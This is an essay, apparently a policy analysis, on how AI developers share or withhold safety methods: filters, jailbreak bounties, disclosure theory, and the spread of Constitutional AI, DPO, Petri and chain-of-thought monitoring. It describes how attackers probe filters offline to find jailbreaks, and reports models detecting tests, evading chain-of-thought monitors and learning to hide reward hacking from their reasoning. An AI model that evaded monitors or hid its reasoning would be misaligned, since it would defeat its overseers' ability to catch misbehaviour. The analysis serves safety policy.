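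These ratings are less reliable than they look. The draft's text lists incident reporting among the safer practices to share and cybersecurity among the riskier ones, but its table reverses them. The inconsistency is understandable because the risk depends on how much detail a company provides. A company can safely share general advice about protecting model weights, but not a map of its own defences. Cybersecurity firms publish general practices and share the details only with smaller groups, and the draft suggests that AI companies do something similar for alignment techniques.

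The ratings also show why developers shouldn't just share whatever is easiest. Background checks and outside audits were among the least risky practices, but the author expected them to improve safety only a little. Alignment techniques and evaluations had "high" ratings for both potential harm and potential benefit.

### Sharing part of a result

A developer with a valuable but sensitive method can share some of it. The developer can publish a redacted version, demonstrate the method on a public model, let a neutral third party report on it, or provide access to the finished model without revealing the method.

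OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is an example of sharing a safety method while withholding other technical details. In this method, GPT-4 grades answers against a written rubric, and the model being trained earns a reward for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. OpenAI left out the model's size, how it built the training data and most of the training method, citing competition and safety. A competitor could copy the rubric idea but would have to work out how to fit it into its own training.

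Redaction can also keep information from attackers. Nathaniel Li and colleagues removed sensitive information from WMDP, their benchmark of weapons-relevant knowledge, before publishing it in 2024. Many of its questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous material, so the benchmark can still indicate what a model knows. Redaction works better for tests than for instructions, because a test remains usable with some questions missing.

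When a developer demonstrates a method on a public model, other people can study the method without learning how the developer trains its own products. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did this in 2025 by training models on data after filtering out text about biological hazards. According to Bengio and colleagues, a model trained on the filtered data was more than ten times as resistant to learning the material later as models safeguarded after initial training. Other researchers can repeat the tests because the models are public.

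The weakness of this approach is that public models may differ from the ones that matter most. A small model may be incapable of the kind of deception that worries frontier developers, and a method that works on it may fail on a much larger model. Developers can reduce this uncertainty by testing several sizes, as Chen and colleagues did, or by saying privately whether the method also worked on their own models.

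A third party can report a conclusion without revealing the secrets behind it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, evaluated Claude 4.6 and found that the model often mentioned that it might be in a test. According to Bengio and colleagues, Apollo concluded that its evaluations couldn't provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment, and Anthropic published this finding. Any developer that relies on similar tests can use this warning without learning how Anthropic trains Claude.

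A third party might also be able to test whether a recipe works on another company's model before its inventor reveals it. One company could give its recipe to an institute, and another could let the institute train a copy of its model. The institute would then tell both whether the recipe had worked. It would need a lot of computing power and very good security, and both companies would have to trust it with information they normally keep secret.

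For ordinary testing, researchers have proposed a less demanding arrangement that hides the model's weights from the evaluator and the tests from the developer. Bengio and colleagues say secure systems for outside testing are possible, but developers have not adopted all of the available methods.

Developers can go further by giving outsiders access to a finished model, so they can see for themselves how it behaves. In 2024, the American and British governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release and published a report on its abilities. They didn't need to know how OpenAI had trained it. Rival developers can test one another's models in the same way.

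Access to a model lets others see whether a safety method worked, but not how to repeat it. It can also reveal more than the developer intended, because a recipient that collects enough of the model's answers can use them for distillation. Tegmark and colleagues report that no current technique prevents this at scale without greatly reducing the model's performance. A company that gives a rival unlimited use of its best model to avoid revealing a training recipe may therefore help the rival more than sharing the recipe would have.

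## Whether publishing misuse safeguards helps attackers

A published description of a misuse filter helps attackers look for gaps in it, but it also helps other developers protect their own models. A developer deciding whether to publish therefore has to guess which group would gain more.

Cryptographers have long faced this problem. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Enemies steal equipment and bribe staff, so designers should keep secret only what they can easily replace. They can make a new key in moments, but a new cipher can take years. Publishing the cipher also lets outsiders find mistakes that its designers missed.

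A good cipher remains almost as secure after its design becomes public. An attacker who knows the full design of a cipher with a 128-bit key still has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys to try. At a trillion keys a second, trying them all would take about 10 billion billion years.

A misuse filter has no equivalent of the key. It is usually a smaller language model, called a classifier, trained on examples to recognize which requests and answers to block. Its weaknesses are the cases its training failed to cover, and nobody has a list of them. If it wrongly passes one disguised request in 10,000, an attacker with a copy can try 100,000 such requests on a private computer and expect about ten to get through. If the attacker tried them on the developer's servers instead, the developer could see the attempts and close the accounts making them.

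Retraining the filter is the closest equivalent to changing the key. But a new key makes the old one useless, while a retrained filter is trained on many of the same examples and may keep many of the same weaknesses. Kerckhoffs's principle is still good advice for developers, who shouldn't rely on keeping the design of their filters secret, but it doesn't show that publishing the design is harmless.

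### When disclosure helps defenders

Programmers like to say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers in the Second World War learned that loose lips sink ships. Both can be right, as the legal scholar Peter Swire argues in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), because disclosure has separate effects on attackers and defenders. Combining the two effects gives four cases:

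| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Open source: publish | Public domain: publishing changes little |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: weigh one against the other | Military: keep it secret |

Secrecy works best against a first attack. A hidden minefield surprises an army once, but hackers can probe a firewall or a popular program thousands of times with little effort and learn from each attempt. A filter on a company's servers is in between, since anyone with an account can probe it but the company can watch them do it.

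Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when there are many of them, when nobody can reach them without also reaching attackers, and when nobody has the authority to make them install a defence. This description fits the thousands of businesses that run downloaded models much better than it fits frontier developers, who are few and can warn one another privately.

In the blog post *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack (2004) objected that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt, and that defenders who guess too low will make bad decisions. It is also hard to know how well information travels through underground markets. Swire agreed in the comments that attackers' learning is often hard to estimate. A developer deciding whether to describe its filter has the same difficulty, because it can't know how much of the description attackers have already worked out.

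*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* reports that fully disclosing flaws in ordinary software made attacks come earlier but did not change their total number. If filters are similar, a developer that can repair them quickly has less to fear from disclosure than one that cannot.

### Flaws that nobody can patch quickly

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warn AI researchers against borrowing their publication rules from computer security. They wrote after OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Critics of the delay used familiar arguments for disclosing software flaws, such as that attackers would build their own version anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat.

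Those arguments work for software because programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks, and most users then get the fix automatically. Other flaws are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often exploits flaws that are similarly hard to fix. When criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone to steal money, they exploited people's habit of trusting familiar voices, which no software update can remove.

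How much a publication helps attackers also depends on whether they could have discovered the same thing themselves and whether they can use it. It most helps those who are skilled enough to apply the idea but not to invent it. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow, rather than justify publishing on the grounds that somebody else would soon have published the same work. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research with potential for misuse will, in a significant fraction of cases, do more to enable misuse than to prevent it.

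That conclusion is mostly about research that produces tools attackers can use directly, such as text generators. A filter is a defence, so knowing how it works helps attackers only if they can use that knowledge to get around it. This does happen. Grover, a model from the University of Washington, could both write fake news and detect it. When its developers used the detector to discard the most obvious fakes, the remaining articles were harder to detect until the developers retrained the detector on many of them.

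Filters on a company's own servers are also much easier to repair than people's trust in voices. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers the protections for models that might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, describes a test of how quickly the company can respond to new jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards). The team split about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks into two halves by date, had a language model write variations on the earlier half, and trained the filter on them. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making a new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one or two hours, but deploying it could take days.

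The repair made the filter wrongly block more harmless questions on one set of advanced biology problems (21.5%, up from 17.9%). Anthropic also expects some attacks to expose fundamental weaknesses that take weeks or months to fix. So the comparison with software holds for most flaws in a filter that its developer controls, but not for the deepest flaws or for downloaded filters that users can't be forced to update.

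### Four levels of disclosure

A developer can disclose a safeguard's existence, its architecture, its training data and thresholds, or its known failures. The architecture is how the parts work together and how the developer trains them. A threshold is the score at which a filter blocks something.

Attackers gain little from learning that a filter exists, because they find out as soon as it blocks them. Developers are fairly open about which safeguards they have. Besides its filters, Anthropic lists slower monitoring that looks for jailbreaks afterwards, manual vetting of customers who get unfiltered access, and outside firms that watch forums and black markets. Secrecy is more useful for monitoring than for filters, since people who don't know they are being watched may be careless, though knowing may deter some of them. Anthropic compromises by disclosing the surveillance of forums and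 black markets but not the names of the firms that do it.

Developers differ more over whether to publish the architecture of their safeguards. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how the company builds its filters. Staff write a list of principles defining what is allowed and what is forbidden, which permits recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude then generates many example requests and answers of both kinds, and the team translates and rephrases them for variety. The team trains one filter on these examples to check users' requests and another to check the model's answers. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against a Claude model without the filters and 4.4% with them. The filters required 23.7% more computation.

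OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, a model with dangerous hacking abilities, in more general terms. It lists refusals trained into the model, filters, later detection of abuse, and stricter treatment of accounts that seem risky. Some of the filters, which OpenAI introduced with an earlier model, read the model's internal activity instead of its text. OpenAI credits "new training techniques" for much of the improvement but doesn't explain them. Another developer would learn what kinds of protection to consider, but not how to build them.

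Training data and thresholds would help attackers more. Someone who knew which examples a filter was trained on could look for dangerous topics they didn't cover, and someone who knew the threshold could keep adjusting a request until it scored just below. Developers mostly publish test results instead. Anthropic reports that its filters blocked 64.6% of items on WMDP, a benchmark of weapons-relevant knowledge, and 100% in an internal trial built around an attack it is worried about. The filters aren't supposed to block everything on WMDP, which leaves out the most dangerous questions, so the lower figure is less alarming than it looks.

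OpenAI says that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of hacking-related jailbreaks, against 59% for the previous model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI wrote its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so older models do badly on them. If the 59% comes from similar prompts, it exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI also ran the system card's jailbreak tests without the filters it uses in its products, so readers can judge how well the model itself refuses, but attackers learn little about the complete defence.

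Known failures are the most sensitive level, and developers report them mainly as counts. Anthropic says its testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks and that it has a fix for each. It also warns that the filters in its products are smaller than those in its public tests and may be less robust. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) discloses that Astra sometimes evaded the systems that monitor its chain of thought when told to do so. This warning is useful to any developer that relies on such monitoring, and it gives attackers no instructions.

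The published version of Anthropic's 2025 report leaves out proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and unfinished analyses. It also keeps the details of how the company expects attackers to behave "internal only". Swire's follow-up article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats security and competition as separate motives for secrecy. Readers of a redacted report usually can't tell which motive explains an omission. They have the same difficulty when a company cites capability spillover as a reason for secrecy.

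### Paying people to find failures

Developers also offer rewards, known as bug bounties, to outsiders who find a way past their safeguards. They pay most for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly any forbidden question. These are some of the programmes:

| Programme | Who could take part | Task | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, prototype filters | Invited testers | Ten questions about weapons | $15,000 |
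| Anthropic, public challenge, February 2025 | Anyone | Eight questions about chemical weapons | $20,000 |
| Anthropic, continuing programme | Accepted applicants | A set of biological questions | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April to July 2026 | Accepted applicants with relevant experience | Five biological questions | $25,000 |

In the first programme, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and none found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. Anthropic used a cheaper version for the public challenge, and nobody broke it for the first five days. By the end of the week, four of the 339 participants who got past the first question had got past all eight, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a truly universal method. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

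Anthropic estimates that the four needed 50 hours each on average, and at least 33. Real attackers would probably need longer, because participants in the challenge learned whether each answer was detailed enough, and the company didn't repair its filters during the week. Someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow an answer to find out whether it was right.

A bounty has to compete with what criminals would pay. A $26,000 reward for 50 hours' work comes to $520 an hour. Anthropic says it will watch black markets for signs that jailbreaks are worth more than it offers, and its top reward has since risen. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out the terms of the continuing programme. According to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), OpenAI's challenge asked for one prompt that would get all five questions answered in a new conversation.

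Anthropic's continuing programme pays participants for finding failures in its safeguards, but they must sign a confidentiality agreement. Without permission, they can't reveal jailbreaks, even ones that Anthropic has fixed, or details of the filters. This keeps working methods away from criminals, but it also prevents a tester who finds a flaw in Claude from warning another company whose model may have the same flaw. Anthropic may publish what participants submit, so it largely decides whether other developers hear about a flaw.

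### What weaker developers gain

In late October 2025, OpenAI went further than publishing a method and released two filters whose weights anyone can download. A business writes a policy and the filter applies it, so the business can change its rules by editing a document. Before that, a business generally had to collect examples of forbidden content and train its own filter.

Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak*, asked specialists whether OpenAI was wise to release its safety filters for download. David Krueger, an AI safety professor, said the release would make it easier to develop ways around these filters and similar ones. Attackers can use software to test huge numbers of prompts against a downloaded filter, and the prompts that get past it sometimes also work on models they can't download. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing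 Institute expected short-term harm but stronger defences in the long run, as more people studied the filters. He also thought the filters would help small companies that couldn't train their own.

Robert Trager of the University of Oxford argued that determined attackers will succeed anyway, so developers may as well have tools that stop less determined ones. His team had recently come across a method that got past every major developer's safeguards about 95% of the time. But this argument treats the two groups as separate, when a determined attacker who finds a jailbreak can post it online for people with no skill or patience to copy. Publishing a filter's weights could lead to more such jailbreaks.

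Attackers can also choose which model to use, so one company's strong filter achieves little if an equally capable model elsewhere has a weak one. In 2025 Anthropic expected that publicly known, highly effective universal jailbreaks would be available for its models on 10–20% of days or less. For example, two developers' models might each have such a jailbreak available on 10% of days, and a third developer's model on every day. An attacker could then get help on any day. If the first two developers published their method, their own figures might double to 20%, while the third's might also fall to 20%. Assuming the jailbreaks occur independently, at least one model would be open on 49% of days, so publication would roughly halve the attacker's opportunities even though it made two of the models easier to misuse.

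But if the third model isn't capable enough to help make a weapon, attackers will care only about the first two. Publication then leaves at least one of them open on 36% of days, up from 19%. And if the third model is capable but its developer ignores the published method, attackers can get help every day, whatever the other developers do.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that publishing a method is easiest to justify when poorly protected models are nearly as capable as the best ones and their developers are likely to adopt the method. Some developers seem willing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that other companies have since added biological-weapons filters similar to Anthropic's, although they might have done so without its example.

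A mistake in a widely copied filter, like one in a shared behaviour specification, would affect every model that used it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, also worried that an industry relying on OpenAI's tools would adopt OpenAI's idea of safety. Nolan points out that OpenAI may also have had a commercial motive for the release, since Anthropic was winning business customers partly through its reputation for stronger safeguards. Giving away similar tools could weaken that advantage, so competition can lead a company to publish a safeguard as well as to hide it.

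### Publishing or sharing in confidence

A developer can instead share what it knows only with other defenders. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had an agreement to do this with vulnerabilities since March 2025, and a 2015 American law was meant to encourage it for threats to computer networks. Private sharing suits newly discovered failures particularly well. Judging by Anthropic's repair times, a company that receives a private warning could often retrain its filter within days, before many attackers had found the flaw.

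Secrets are harder to keep as the group grows. If each member has a 2% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of a leak is about 10% in a group of five and 64% in a group of 50. But a group of five leaves out most of the companies that need help, along with academics who might find a better fix. Members also need to agree on which warnings are urgent. OpenAI says it is working with industry partners on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which could help them decide.

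General descriptions of a safeguard's architecture seem worth publishing, because they help less experienced developers most and skilled attackers can discover much of the same information by probing. The case for publishing training data, thresholds and unfixed failures is much weaker, since a small group of defenders can use them without making them public. Publishing a filter's weights is harder to judge. Small companies could use the filter immediately, but attackers could also practise evading it in private, so a developer would do better to release a filter that it doesn't rely on for its own most dangerous models.

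Publishing a jailbreak after defenders have had time to fix it is riskier than publishing an ordinary software flaw after the same delay, because a jailbreak that no longer works on Claude may still work on other models, including downloaded ones that nobody will update. Anthropic therefore has a reasonable argument for keeping even fixed jailbreaks from the public, but not from other developers that could use them to test their own filters.

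## How published safety techniques spread between developers

The case for publishing a safeguard or other alignment technique depends on other developers using it. For the technique to make a rival's models safer, someone at the rival has to notice it, reproduce it, adapt it to the company's own models and put it into production. Outsiders learn that the company has adopted the technique only if the company says so.

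Noticing a published technique is the easiest step, although researchers publish far more papers than any team can read. Reproducing it takes know-how that the paper may not include. Adapting it can create problems that its inventor never faced. For example, a company that mostly sells a programming assistant may find that the new training makes the assistant worse at programming, and its customers will notice that sooner than they notice a drop in deception.

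Engineers need better evidence to use a technique in a released model than researchers need to try it in the first place. Often the only published results come from the company that invented the technique and tested it on its own models. A technique is much more likely to be adopted if it is cheap and easy to install. *Building Trust* (2024), for example, attributes the spread of encrypted web connections partly to free certificates that website owners could easily obtain. It argues that AI safety is unlikely to spread as smoothly, because a safer model may be less capable.

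Companies have little reason to disclose that they use a rival's technique. Crediting a rival is poor advertising, and explaining how a model uses the technique reveals something about its training. Public documents therefore understate adoption. If 25% of developers used a technique and 40% of those said so, someone who read every developer's reports would find it at only 10% of developers.

### Why using research takes research

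Some companies get much further through these steps than others. Economists still use the explanation Cohen and Levinthal offered in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990). A firm's absorptive capacity is its ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially, and they argued that this depends mostly on what the firm already knows. In one experiment they cite, students who had learned the programming language Pascal learned Lisp much more effectively than students who were new to programming. Firms that do their own research have a similar advantage in using other people's research.

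A developer needs more than one well-read expert to adopt published alignment techniques. Cohen and Levinthal describe "gatekeepers" who follow outside research and explain it to their colleagues, but the colleagues need some background of their own to understand the explanation. A developer could employ someone who reads every alignment paper and still use none of them if the team that trains its models can't tell which ones matter.

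A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in. It no longer recognises important developments, so it sees no reason to invest, and catching up gets more expensive. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout".

Absorptive capacity also limits free-riding, since a company that does no research can't make much use of what others publish. In the earlier example of four developers, each gained 3·ln(1+G) from G units of research, at a cost of 1 per unit, and a developer acting alone would do 2 units. If its rivals have published 8 units and it can use them all without effort, it will do no research of its own.

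Now suppose that it can use only a fraction r/(1+r) of its rivals' work, where r is the amount of research it does itself. One unit of its own lets it use half of theirs, and three units let it use three quarters. Its gain is then

3·ln(1 + r + 8r/(1+r)),

and its best choice is about 1.4 units. The rivals' generosity still reduces its research, but from 2 units to 1.4 and not to zero.

A company with hardly any safety researchers probably has the greatest need for published techniques but is least able to use them, though some techniques take less expertise to adopt than others. Cohen and Levinthal expect a firm's own research to help it use outside knowledge most when that knowledge is complex or doesn't match the firm's needs, and not at all when anyone can use it without special expertise. Any company that trains large models already employs people who understand reinforcement learning,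 so it could probably follow a paper on a new training method, but interpretability would be harder for it. Downloadable software takes less expertise than either, which makes free-riding easier but also makes the free-rider's models safer.

Most of the research on absorptive capacity is about other industries. *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity*, a review written twenty years after the original paper, found plenty of empirical evidence but also many different theories about what the term means. Any estimate of how large a safety team a developer needs to use its rivals' work is still a guess.

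### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (December 2022) describes one of the best-known alignment techniques, which trains a model to be harmless without people labelling harmful answers. In the first stage, the model answers a request, criticises its answer according to a written principle, and rewrites it. The team then trains the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model produces pairs of answers, and an AI system picks the one in each pair that better follows the principles. These choices replace human ratings in the reinforcement learning that follows, which is why people also call this stage "AI feedback".

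Anthropic wanted to find out whether AI systems could help supervise other AI systems. It also wanted a model that explained its objections to harmful requests instead of dodging them, and principles that people could read. A more practical reason was that it could change its rules without paying for a new set of human ratings, a saving any competitor would also want.

Google researchers tested AI feedback in September 2023. On a summarising task, people preferred the resulting model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human feedback. That December, Google's technical report on its first Gemini models credited Anthropic's technique and described adapting it by using Google's own content policies as the constitution. This is unusually complete evidence of adoption, because a rival tested the idea, changed it to suit its own rules, put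 it into a product and publicly reported doing so.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek credited Anthropic's constitutional AI technique in its December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek used the model's own votes to judge answers to open-ended questions, and reported that the answers improved. So at least part of what spread was a cheap way to improve quality, which may have little to do with preventing harm.

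Other companies may have developed similar methods independently. In September 2022, three months before Anthropic's paper, DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow written rules using people's judgements of when it broke them. The rubric grading that OpenAI described for GPT-4 in March 2023 looks a lot like AI feedback, but OpenAI could easily have developed it without Anthropic's help. Several companies found human ratings slow and expensive, and their models had just become good enough to replace some of the raters.

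### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) came from Stanford University in May 2023, so no company had a competitive reason to withhold it. It does much the same job as RLHF but is simpler, because it trains the main model directly on people's choices between answers, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

The trick is to run RLHF's mathematics backwards. If RLHF worked perfectly, each answer would end up with the probability

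new probability = old probability × e^(r/k) / Z,

where r is the answer's reward, k controls how closely the model stays to its starting point, and Z is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The change in an answer's probability therefore shows how much reward the model implicitly gives it. Let a be the new probability of answer A divided by its old probability, and b the same ratio for answer B. Z is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels when one compares the two rewards. The standard model of human choice then gives

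chance that people prefer A to B = a^k / (a^k + b^k).

If k is 1, a model that has doubled the probability of A and halved the probability of B predicts that people will prefer A 80% of the time. Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the choices people made.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) reports that its method, DPO, does as well as existing forms of RLHF, or better, with "virtually no tuning". *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes DPO training as more stable. Developers therefore need much less of the know-how that made RLHF difficult to copy. The 2023 paper left open how well DPO would handle unfamiliar requests, and its experiments covered only models with up to 6 billion parameters, which was weak evidence for a company training much larger ones.

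Mistral, a French developer, used DPO on the chat version of its Mixtral model in December 2023, seven months after the paper appeared. Meta used it for Llama 3 the following April. In a report that July, Meta said it had also tried the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, but DPO needed less computing power and produced models that followed instructions better. Its engineers made two changes to keep training stable, one of which was to ignore the markers that separate parts of a conversation. Meta's largest model had 405 billion parameters, nearly 70 times as many as the largest in the Stanford experiments. Meta's report supplied some of the evidence and know-how that the original paper lacked.

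DPO shows how fast an alignment technique can spread when it's simple and saves money. It is much weaker evidence about how techniques that make a model safer but more expensive would spread, since Meta would have had good reason to adopt DPO even if it had no interest in safety.

### Petri and other shared tests

A company can also release a technique as software, which saves other developers most of the work of reproducing it. Anthropic did this in October 2025 with Petri, a tool for finding misbehaviour in AI models. According to Anthropic's *Petri*, the researcher describes a situation to test, and an AI agent then plays the users and simulates the software tools in a long conversation with the model. Petri then scores the model's behaviour. Testing a new suspicion takes the researcher only minutes.

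The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that Petri builds on Inspect, testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute, and that Anthropic used Petri in a collaboration with OpenAI before releasing it. The institute later made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic says it has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and names the institute as an outside user, but it doesn't name any rival developer that uses the tool routinely. This documents adoption by a government body, which is easier to achieve than adoption by a competitor.

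A competitor might worry that Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models, defines misbehaviour in a way that makes Claude look good. Partly to address this concern, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Petri's third version lets users change the agent that runs the test separately from the model being tested. Because models often work out that they are in an artificial test, an add-on runs the test with the instructions and surrounding software that the model would have in real use. A rival could do all this on its own computers without telling Anthropic, so Anthropic may never find out how widely developers use Petri.

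The spread of other tests is easier to trace. In April 2026, Tyler Tracy and colleagues published LinuxArena, which tests whether monitors can catch AI agents misbehaving in realistic software environments. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) compared what leading developers report about monitoring and found LinuxArena results from both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both companies had therefore adopted the test within about six months.

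Another measurement has also spread, but it is less clear whether developers copied it from one another. In March 2026 OpenAI became the first developer to report, in the safety document for a new model, how much better a monitor does when it can read the chain of thought as well as the model's actions. By October, Google DeepMind was reporting the same comparison for Gemini 4 Argon, and Anthropic had its own version. They may have followed OpenAI, but researchers from all three companies had jointly called for such reporting in 2025. OpenAI has released data and code for its monitoring tests and says it hopes other developers will use them. Some of the tests rely on private data, though, and Davies and Bearman found that the companies' methods still differ too much for direct comparison.

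### Keeping the chain of thought out of training rewards

The last case is a rule about training. Developers often reward a model for good answers, but many safety researchers think they shouldn't also reward it for a chain of thought that looks good. A model that plans to cheat sometimes writes "Let's hack" in its reasoning, where a monitor can catch it. If training penalises such phrases, the model may learn to leave them out and cheat anyway. Researchers at OpenAI demonstrated this in March 2025.

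Four months later, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and elsewhere published a joint position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). It explains that in the usual design of language models, any sufficiently long sequence of reasoning has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory, so it is hard for a model to hide a complicated plan completely. But rewarding particular kinds of reasoning could make the text a less accurate record of how the model reasons. Rewarding final answers could do the same, because the same parts of the model help to write the reasoning and the answers.

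"Chain of Thought Monitorability" recommends that developers "consider the impact" of their decisions on monitoring. This is much weaker than the rule against training on the chain of thought that is often attributed to the paper. Korbak and colleagues allow that a developer might reasonably accept slightly worse monitoring in exchange for a large improvement in alignment, and they warn that firm commitments could rule out better safety methods. They wrote as individuals and made no promises for their employers.

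A month later, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) said that the company had put no direct pressure on the chain of thought of two models it was releasing for download, citing both its own research and the joint paper. The card clearly documents the practice, but it is poor evidence that OpenAI learned it from anybody else. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, it had already said that it couldn't train the chain of thought to comply with its policies if it wanted to monitor what the model was thinking.

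Google DeepMind's public statements are mostly about research. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, announced joint work on monitoring that would build on the collaboration with OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan published an essay calling for more scrutiny of training practices that could make reasoning opaque. Both are weaker evidence than a statement about how the company trained a particular model. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) presents a similarly cautious shared industry position, calling monitoring a useful layer of defence but "not a silver bullet".

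A company can accept a rule and still break it, as Anthropic has. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three incidents that Anthropic had itself disclosed. The company exposed Claude Opus 4's chain of thought to its training rewards, apparently because it hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid this. A technical error later exposed the chain of thought in a tiny fraction of Claude Opus 4.6's training. Another error affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, as well as some of the training of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

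The larger error should have been easy to find. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, suggests that inspecting 100 random examples would probably have been enough. If 8% of episodes had the fault, the chance of seeing at least one would be over 99.9%. For the smaller error, which affected less than 0.01% of episodes, the chance would be at most about 1%. A more thorough check would change only the chain of thought and test whether the reward changed. Redwood Research guesses that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. It also notes that Anthropic wasn't relying much on this kind of monitoring in its case that the models were safe, so the rule may have had low priority.

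Nobody outside a company can currently check whether it follows the rule. Davies and Bearman rated 21 things that developers could disclose about monitoring. Training pressure on the chain of thought scored highest on how much outsiders would learn from it and lowest on how well they could verify it. Because it is also commercially sensitive, Davies and Bearman left it out of their recommendations and instead suggested measuring the results, for example by testing whether the written reasoning is readable and accurate. They want qualified outsiders to see the full reasoning and repeat those tests.

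Even if every developer followed the rule perfectly, chains of thought might still become harder to monitor. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that the model could do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI released it anyway. News reports attributed the change partly to a new design that lets the model reason more internally, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. If the reports are right, a developer could keep its rewards away from the chain of thought and still lose much of the benefit by changing the model's architecture.

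### People who change employers

Techniques also spread when researchers change employers. Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on RLHF or related research at OpenAI, so Anthropic didn't have to learn the method from a paper. John Schulman, who led the team behind ChatGPT, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in August 2024 and left for the start-up Thinking Machines about six months later. Researchers like him take with them know-how that publications leave out. California bans most non-compete agreements, so companies there find it hard to stop researchers from joining competitors, although departing staff are not allowed to take trade secrets.

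Hiring doesn't fully replace a company's own research. Cohen and Levinthal point out that new technical staff take a long time to become useful, especially in developing products, because they have to learn how their new employer works. A safety researcher who joins a company with no safety team would also have few colleagues able to use what they know. Experienced researchers are expensive, so their knowledge mostly goes to rich companies that already do safety research.

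Staff moves and joint projects make it harder to tell how much publication helps a technique spread, because a method can turn up at a second company soon after a paper appears even if nobody there needed the paper. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the joint position paper, the paper's first author, Tomek Korbak, calls one of his co-authors "my OpenAI colleague". Korbak was at the UK's AI Security Institute when the paper came out, so the phrase could mean that he had since changed jobs or just that the two had worked together. Either would be a way for ideas to reach OpenAI.

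A citation in a technical report is the best public evidence of adoption, since it at least shows that the company knew where the idea came from. If a report describes a similar method without a citation, the company may have adopted the published technique, developed the method independently or got it from a new employee, and probably only people inside the company know which.

### How long it takes

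No published study seems to have measured how quickly alignment techniques spread or what share of developers adopt them. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) comes closest, sorting safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into 11 categories, but it does not track how anyone used the research.

In the cases here, DPO took about seven months to appear in a Mistral model and about 11 to appear in one from Meta. Constitutional AI took about a year to reach Google's reports and about two years to reach DeepSeek's. These times run until a company disclosed using the technique, so actual use must have started earlier. The cases cover only techniques that are famous because they spread, and a fair sample would include those that nobody picked up. Mistral, Meta and DeepSeek also released these models for download,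 and companies that do that tend to say more about training than those that keep their models private.

A proper study could take every alignment technique published in a given year, look for it in each developer's later reports, and ask staff in confidence about any that don't appear there. Knowing how many techniques companies tried and rejected, and why, would be especially useful. A developer that had failed to reproduce a rival's result could save others a lot of work by saying so, but it has even less reason to publish a failure than a success.

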